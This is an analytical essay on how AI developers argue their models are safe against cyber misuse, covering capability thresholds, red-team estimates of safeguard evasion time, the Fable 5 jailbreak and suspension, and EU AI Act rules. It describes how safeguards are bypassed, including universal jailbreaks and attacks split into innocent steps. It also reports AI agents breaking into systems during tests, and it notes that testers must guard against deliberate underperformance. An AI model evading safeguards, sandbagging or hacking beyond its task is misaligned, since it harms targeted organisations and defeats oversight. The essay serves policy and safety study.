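The published evidence doesn't settle whether inability can still be claimed for Mythos 5.2. The model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but finding flaws is only part of running a cyber operation. The two models scored about the same on Anthropic's other cyber tests, according to Mediasat. On ExploitGym, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39%, and some of the tasks are impossible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports scores of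 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated High, and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical. If the companies ran the test in the same way, which is uncertain, Mythos 5.2's score falls between those two.

Anthropic doesn't rest its releases on the Tier 2 claim alone. In June, it conceded in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. Since then, it has argued that safeguards address this danger and that its models are incapable of the greater danger in Tier 2.

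### Designating too late or too early

A developer that designates a model too late leaves attackers with a capable model and weak safeguards. If it designates too early, it gets in the way of defenders for no benefit. Let *p* be the chance that the model has reached the threshold, *L* the cost of designating it late and *E* the cost of designating it early. The developer should designate when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*, which is the same as:

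*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*)

| Cost of a late designation, compared with an early one | Designate if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times as high | 17% |
| 20 times as high | 5% |
| 100 times as high | 1% |

"We cannot rule it out" is a sensible trigger for designating a model as over the threshold if designating it too late is many times worse than designating it too early, but an overreaction if the two errors are about equally bad.

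Safeguards can also block defenders' legitimate work. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5.1's safeguards would block some harmless work because it had chosen a wider safety margin. With Fable 5.2, about ten weeks later, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60%, and the company says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

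GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, although Mozilla had already hardened the browser with several generations of AI models. While defenders wait for such a model, flaws like these stay open and an attacker might find them. Vetted access reduces this risk, as it did for Mozilla, which got its fixes while the public had no access to the model. It helps less when a small company has never applied for vetting and may not know that it could.

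Some of the alarm also overstates what a release makes available. OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that users need separate approval for its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that OpenAI put abilities comparable to GPT-6 Cyber's on open sale within two weeks, so banks must assume that attackers have the same tools as they do. That argument holds only if attackers can get past OpenAI's limits.

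Other doubters think thresholds get too much attention. Jon Abbott, who runs the security firm ThreatAware, took OpenAI's December warning seriously but argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* that the best defence was still "nailing the fundamentals first". That is good advice for a company with an unpatched server, but it helps less against a zero-day.

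LeCun's suspicion about motives also deserves some weight, because a company that calls its own model dangerous gets publicity and may get rules that burden its competitors. The Astra designation is a poor example, since it came with paused work and a delayed release. The suspicion is more plausible when a developer announces a danger without evidence that outsiders can check, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

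Giving up the inability claim too early looks less harmful than giving it up too late, mainly because a developer can correct the early error. Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards within weeks, but no developer can take back an exploit that an attacker has already built. The early error would look worse if vetting stayed slow or left out most small defenders, because every precaution would then burden them while well-resourced attackers looked for other models.

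## Arguing from safeguards instead of inability

A developer that accepts its model could do serious damage has to show that few people will manage to misuse it and that trying will take a lot of effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example. In it, a hypothetical developer claims that its AI assistant, with safeguards on, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The paper leaves the kind of harm open, but some of its evidence concerns pathogens. It also models only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Both choices cause problems when a developer applies the method to hacking.

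### How testers estimate the effort of misuse

Experts first write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered to cause the harm. A red team, working on the developer's behalf, then tries to get past the safeguards and obtain those answers from the model. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). For each tester, the developer plots the requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards, then combines the curves and extrapolates to longer efforts.

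The estimate depends on the testers' skill and incentives. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them for results and give them no shares in the company, since a shareholder gains if the model passes. Testers can reword requests and start with the easiest ones, which real attackers often can't do.

Account bans need a separate test, because repeatedly banning testers would leave them little time to look for weaknesses. The developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long a banned user needs to regain access. Suppose testers take 30 days to get 200 requests answered and would have lost five accounts, each of which takes two days to replace. The estimated effort is 30 + 5 × 2 = 40 days.

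### From effort to uplift

Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker makes the same requests with or without safeguards but takes longer when they are on. If *Q* is the number of requests an attacker makes per day and *E*(*r*) is the time needed to evade safeguards for *r* requests, then:

*p*(guarded, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unguarded, *r*/*Q*)

Here *p* is the chance of success after a given time. An attacker who makes 10 requests a day needs 20 days to make 200 requests to an unguarded model. Evading the safeguards adds 40 days, so reaching the same chance of success takes 60 days.

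The effect on harm depends on how many attackers would keep going that long. Experts estimate this as a distribution *f*(*t*) of the time attackers are willing to spend, counting only attempts of more than two weeks. With *a* attempts a year and damage *D* per success, the yearly risk is:

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this with the guarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the uplift. (In the paper's formula for the second case, the curve for the unguarded model appears instead, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, it would make a guarded model seem to reduce harm.)

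Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that takes 80 days without AI. Anyone who finishes has a 20% chance of success, and each success costs the victim $5 million.

| Case | Days needed | Attackers willing to spend that long | Successes a year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80 | 4 | 0.8 | $4 million |
| Unguarded model | 20 | 50 | 10 | $50 million |
| Guarded model | 60 | 10 | 2 | $10 million |

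The model adds $46 million a year without safeguards and $6 million with them. It saves an attacker 60 days, so if the safeguards took more than 60 days to evade, the attacker would do better without the model and there would be no uplift.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. A developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic values, but values that are too pessimistic will make the evaluation raise repeated false alarms. The inputs are no easier to estimate than SaferAI's numbers of gangs and attempts, although a developer can measure the evasion time directly.

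### Keeping the estimate valid after release

An inability argument usually weakens gradually as tools and prompts improve, but a safeguards argument can fail overnight if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer almost any forbidden request. In the example, the 40 days of evasion would disappear and the yearly loss would rise towards $50 million.

The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after release, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month was fast enough by simulating a sudden and total failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices need time to carry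 out an attack.

Hacking can be much faster. GPT-6.2 Astra once got through the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in just over five hours, so an attacker with a working jailbreak could finish long before a one-month deadline. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question. They also assume in their simulation that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic because hacking can be profitable.

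### What survives from an inability case

A developer that has already written an inability case can keep a good part of it.

| Part of the case | In an inability argument | In a safeguards argument |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Sets how much harm is too much | The same |
| Risk models | Name the attacker, method and target | The same, plus how long the attacker will persist |
| Capability tests | Show that the model is too weak | Show how much harm the safeguards have to prevent |
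| Pass marks | Separate safe scores from dangerous ones | A limit on the remaining harm replaces them |
| Elicitation | Draws out the model's full ability | Must also draw out the testers' full ability to evade safeguards |
| Monitoring | Mainly covers novel attacks | Supports the case against every attack |

The new argument still includes some inability claims. The developer has to claim that the model can't add serious risk by any route other than the one it has guarded, and it supports this claim with expert judgement of capability tests. Clymer and colleagues also dismiss the model's own rare misbehaviour, partly because their assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own. A developer of a cyber-capable model can't reuse that reasoning now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face without a malicious user.

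### Protections for cyber-capable models in 2026

The simplest protection is to let few people use the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, the partners in Project Glasswing included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organisations. In the uplift model, restricting access mainly reduces the number of attackers who can reach Mythos Preview, not the time each one needs. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Each addition helps more defenders but also creates more accounts that someone could steal or abuse.

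Anthropic said from the start that it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. An inability argument would apply equally to both, because they have the same abilities. Any difference in risk comes from who can use them and what the safeguards block.

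Fable's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and, as a "safety margin", some that are probably harmless. Like the margin below a capability threshold, this leaves room for error, because a classifier that makes a small mistake will let through a request that is probably harmless.

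Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which isn't capable enough to complete them. The safeguards argument for Fable therefore depends partly on Opus being unable to complete those requests.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers its newest Mythos model only to vetted organisations, and security teams can apply for verified access to advanced cyber abilities that are otherwise blocked on several other models. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Some verified cyber customers can keep an existing exemption from this retention until Anthropic finishes a system for monitoring data stored on the customer's own infrastructure. This leaves a gap in the evidence about some users of the least restricted model,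 although Anthropic has vetted them.

OpenAI also divides access to its Astra models into a public tier with stricter cyber limits and a tier with wider cyber access for vetted users. The two tiers need different evidence. For the public tier, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards are hard to evade. For the vetted tier, it has to show that it chose the right people and would notice if one of them, or someone using a stolen account, attacked a company.

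All these protections fail if someone steals the model's weights and runs a copy. Clymer and colleagues assume that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, which is a weak assumption for a model that states would want for hacking. For models at its cyber threshold, Google recommends security designed to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It reasons that automated defences could limit the harm from a theft, so the benefit of stronger security would not justify slowing innovation. A safeguards case that relies on this level of security should include an estimate of the harm if a state steals the model.

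### Failed safeguards and the June suspension

Every system that the AI Security Institute had tested by December 2025 was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time the Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That is real progress, but several hours is far less than the 40 days in the invented example. A novice would need longer, unless an expert published the method.

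On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. Government agencies, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

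The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past the safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

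The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. Meanwhile, OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no uplift, and the company's safeguards argument still holds because it never required perfect safeguards. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and outsiders haven't seen the government's evidence. The protection implied by the 99% figure also depends on monitoring. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each, at least one would get through about 63% of the time, so the developer has to notice the failed attempts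 and ban the account.

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was. Anthropic and its partners have proposed judging a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion covers experts as well as novices, since a bypass scores high if it greatly speeds up experts' work. None of the four directly covers how many targets an attacker could hit before the developer blocked the bypass.

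### Why hacking is hard to guard against

A security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same program. A classifier can screen the request but not what the person will do with the answer, so a stricter setting blocks more requests from both. Suppose one in every 1,000 security requests comes from an attacker, and the classifier blocks 99% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 990 harmful ones and 49,950 harmless ones, or about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one.

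Verified access eases this problem by giving the engineer another way to use the model's cyber capabilities. It also relies on identity for much of the screening that classifiers do for public users, and identity is imperfect evidence of intent.

An attacker can also split an attack into steps that look innocent. In the freight company attack, the criminal needs to learn how a remote-login server works, copy files between machines and encrypt records, all of which administrators do every day. A classifier that judges each exchange separately may find nothing wrong. A developer that keeps conversations and looks for patterns across them is more likely to detect the attack, though it can't see what the same person asks another company's model. Clymer and colleagues let their testers break requests into parts, so their estimate of evasion time should reflect this weakness. But hacking has so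 many routes to harm that no fixed set of requests will cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a harmful task that is especially close to legitimate work, reasoning that testers who can't get help with that task probably can't get help with the rest.

The method's focus on novices is an even bigger limitation. A novice who has to spend 40 days evading safeguards for a single attack may well give up, but a gang that spends the same 40 days finding one lasting bypass can use it against 200 companies, which works out to about five hours per attack. Safeguards that stop most novices could barely slow a large operation unless the developer closes each bypass quickly enough to keep forcing the gang to start again. For cyber, a developer should report how long a bypass takes to find, how long it lasts, and how many attacks it could support in that time.

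### Open weights and the limits of any one developer's safeguards

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use or ban accounts, and users can often undo the refusal training easily. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of recent open models. The best of them performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

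Open models can also be much cheaper. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but a gang with thousands of poorly defended targets might accept a weaker model at about a seventieth of the price.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's to become available during 2027. Help Net Security reported that he based this on a lag of 4 to 6 months. Counting 4 to 7 months from Astra's release in September 2026 gives a date between January and April 2027, so his forecast allows for some delay. This is sensible because AISI measured the gap on models from before the largest recent jumps and warned that open models might not repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

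If Haigh is right, safeguards on closed models mainly give defenders time. A developer could keep misuse of its own model rare while the total harm from AI rose because attackers had switched to an open one. Better defences are the main remedy left. Haigh wants organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, which would lower an attacker's chance of success whichever model the attacker used.

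### Does a weakly guarded rival make a release safe?

When Google decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it can consider what other models are available. Google reasons in its framework that its release is likely to add little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. Other factors include the strength of Google's own safeguards and the history of misuse. Anthropic made a similar argument in June when it pointed out that other models could reproduce the Amazon findings.

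The reasoning is sound for a single release, because an attacker who can already download an equally good model without safeguards gains little from a second one. Strict safeguards on the second model would still hinder defenders.

The argument that a model adds little harm beyond what rival models already make possible works badly when several developers rely on it. Suppose yearly losses are $100 million with no AI, $240 million if either of two similar models is available without safeguards, and $250 million if both are. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only $10 million, given that the other is available. Together the models add $150 million, so $130 million of the increase is attributed to neither developer. Google defines its cyber threshold by comparison with a world without generative AI, which would count the whole increase, but when deciding whether to release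 a model, it can compare that model with rivals' models instead.

"Similarly capable" also has to cover price and speed as well as success rates. The comparison is most convincing when the rival is an open model that matches Google's in cost and ability, because nobody can recall its weights. It is much weaker when the rival model is closed, because its developer could fix or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable within weeks of its launch. If Google had relied on the rival's weak safeguards, its own model might then be the easiest to misuse. A developer using this argument should therefore name the models it compares its own with and reassess its release whenever one of them changes.

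## Meeting the EU Code of Practice on cyber offence

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models sold there to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to those models' capabilities. Developers can't change these requirements as they can their own frameworks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them in its safety and security chapter. A developer that signs the chapter commits to assessing cyber offence for every model in scope.

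The Act uses a training threshold of 10^25 computing operations to help identify such models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's drafters said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

### What counts as cyber offence

The Code defines cyber offence as risks "from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can create this risk by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers or significantly increasing the potential impact of offensive operations. The Code's examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit writing, operational use and "attack scaling".

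The definition covers novices by mentioning barriers to entry, and its last example covers scale. It doesn't mention experts, but it covers them if the model increases the damage they could do. It probably doesn't cover an expert who finishes the same attack in a fifth of the time and then stops, but it probably does cover one who uses the saved time to attack four more companies.

The invented model left novices stuck but made a gang twenty times as productive, and whether it reached OpenAI's High level depended on the meaning of "including by". The Code avoids that problem because, under its glossary, "including" introduces a minimum to which other items can be added. There is still some doubt about whether the gang's attacks fit the Code's definition, since they are large-scale but not very sophisticated. In doubtful cases, signatories have to interpret the definition in light of how likely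 and how severe the harm is, which favours counting the model.

This definition only determines what a developer has to assess. The developer still decides how much cyber capability is too much.

### One model, from first evidence to release

Suppose the developer of the invented model, with which the gang carries out 20 successful attacks for $1 million, has signed the Code.

The developer needs a framework at least two weeks before release. In it, the developer defines and justifies its risk tiers and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached. Inability arguments rarely include such a forecast, though readers could use one to judge when to expect the argument to fail.

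To assess the risk, the developer first gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past attacks, expert interviews and the abilities of rival models. It then writes scenarios and works out how each could lead to harm. The Code lets the developer choose how many scenarios to write, provided the number is "appropriate". If this developer wrote only a scenario about a novice attacker, it would find no added risk, but that choice would be hard to defend because the definition treats greater impact as a separate route to harm.

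The rules on testing are the most detailed. Testers have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenarios could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough time. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This rule addresses problems like the one Irregular had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when it had too little time to try out an important feature. Independent outside testers must also evaluate the model, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe" or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

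The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Under the Code, it can give these estimates in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers, with a range of percentages for probability and a range of damages in euros for severity.

Next, the developer compares the model with its tiers. For cyber offence, the tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, though the developer can add other measures such as risk estimates. Suppose it set its first tier at 10 successful attacks per $1 million and its second at 100. The model has reached the first tier, so the developer has to show that safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

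The comparison must include a safety margin that accounts for later gains in capability, weak testing and safeguards that fail. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so the developer has to choose the rate of capability growth and the period it must cover. The developer can go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risk again.

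### What the AI Office receives

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The report must include a justification for finding the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions serve much the same purpose as the defeaters in a safety case.

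The report also contains all relevant test results, an explanation of how the developer scored them, any available reports from outside testers, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must add any other transcript that materially helps to explain the risk. A transcript like the one in which a model scored zero on an impossible task but tried to break into AISI's systems would probably qualify.

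The developer must send the Office the report by the day of release, redacting only what national security law requires. If the Office believes that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code therefore gives the Office a detailed account of the release but does not require its approval beforehand. A signatory has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

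A developer must update the report when something seriously undermines the report's reasoning, such as new tools that make the model more capable. It must also send an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

If the model contributes to a serious incident, the developer has to report it quickly.

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
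|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The deadline starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. If the gang attacks 200 freight companies and nobody connects the break-ins with the model, the deadline never starts. After the first report, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

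### Where inability is enough

An inability argument alone can satisfy the Code's test for acceptable risk. If the lowest cyber tier is justified and a model stays below it by a sensible margin, the developer can release the model without special cyber safeguards, because the Code requires "appropriate" safeguards and its glossary defines that word in terms of what is necessary.

Under the Code, a developer that makes this argument still needs scenarios, tests, outside evaluators, a Model Report and monitoring after release. It also has to protect the model's weights from theft, unless anyone can download a more capable model. This is stricter than Google's framework, which recommends no level of weight security for a model below its cyber threshold.

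An inability argument would be inadequate if the developer tested only what novices could do with the model, or tested it with weaker tools than the attackers in its own scenarios would have. It would also be inadequate if the model is below the tier today but will foreseeably make the risk unacceptable soon, because the developer must address that risk before proceeding.

OpenAI's and Google's published cyber thresholds fit the Code's wording poorly. Signatories need at least one cyber tier that the model has not reached, but OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the highest level in its framework. Tiers also need to be measurable and based on capabilities, but Google defines its cyber threshold by expected harm and specifies no capability. Either company may have given the AI Office more detail than it has published.

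### The route for "similarly safe" models

A developer can avoid some of the work by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

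The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- It creates no materially different risk scenario.
- It scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- It has no known difference, for example in its design or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

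A developer could use a highly capable model as the safe reference model if safeguards had made its risks acceptable, but the new model would then need safeguards about as good. This route suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but it isn't available for a new frontier model with much higher cyber scores.

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT agent was barely more capable than o3 had a similar form, and its weakness applies here too. Under the Code, a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment. Small gains could also add up if the developer used each release as the reference for the next. The Code doesn't make clear whether a model that skipped outside evaluation can itself become a reference. If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and cyber capabilities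 may double in less time than that.

### A voluntary code and a binding law

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. However, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

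The Commission listed 21 signatories to the code as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign and is not on the list, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is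 €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

### The Commission's first requests

Enforcement began after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into systems during cyber tests. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said just before the enforcement powers took effect that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public.

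The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that in October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, which she didn't name. She also said that the risks from AI were currently mainly in cybersecurity.

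The companies answered, but on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A five-day deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident is little help if the developer hasn't noticed it.

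*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Some press reports in October called this an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a restriction on any model over cyber offence.

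The Commission may also face a legal challenge over incidents during testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Signatories to the Code commit to tracking serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release, so they would struggle to argue that the Code exempts tests. However, a voluntary code can't give the Commission powers that the Act doesn't.

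### Developers still choose the tiers

The developer of the invented model set its first tier at 10 successful attacks per $1 million. The model reached 20, so it needed safeguards. If the developer had set the tier at 50 and halved it to 25 for a margin, the same model would have been below it. The Code requires the developer to justify either number but doesn't specify which is right.

In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made a related criticism in an open letter, which Uuk summarises. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including test results, and to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market.

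The drafters reply that the Code should develop along with the technology. Its recitals describe finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and in their statement the drafters call for updates to the Code and continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply. They also limit the developer's choice by requiring it to define measurable tiers, justify them and submit the reasoning to a regulator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond industry practice at the time.

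Test scores would soon go out of date, which is a good reason not to write them into the Code. The case for leaving the amount of harm open is weaker, because a figure for unacceptable damage doesn't become obsolete each time a new model comes out. The AI Office could use its guidance to set such a figure, or to require every signatory to report the same few measurements for novices, experts and scale. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment. It could use them to check a developer's scores, but it would still need its own view on where the tier belongs.
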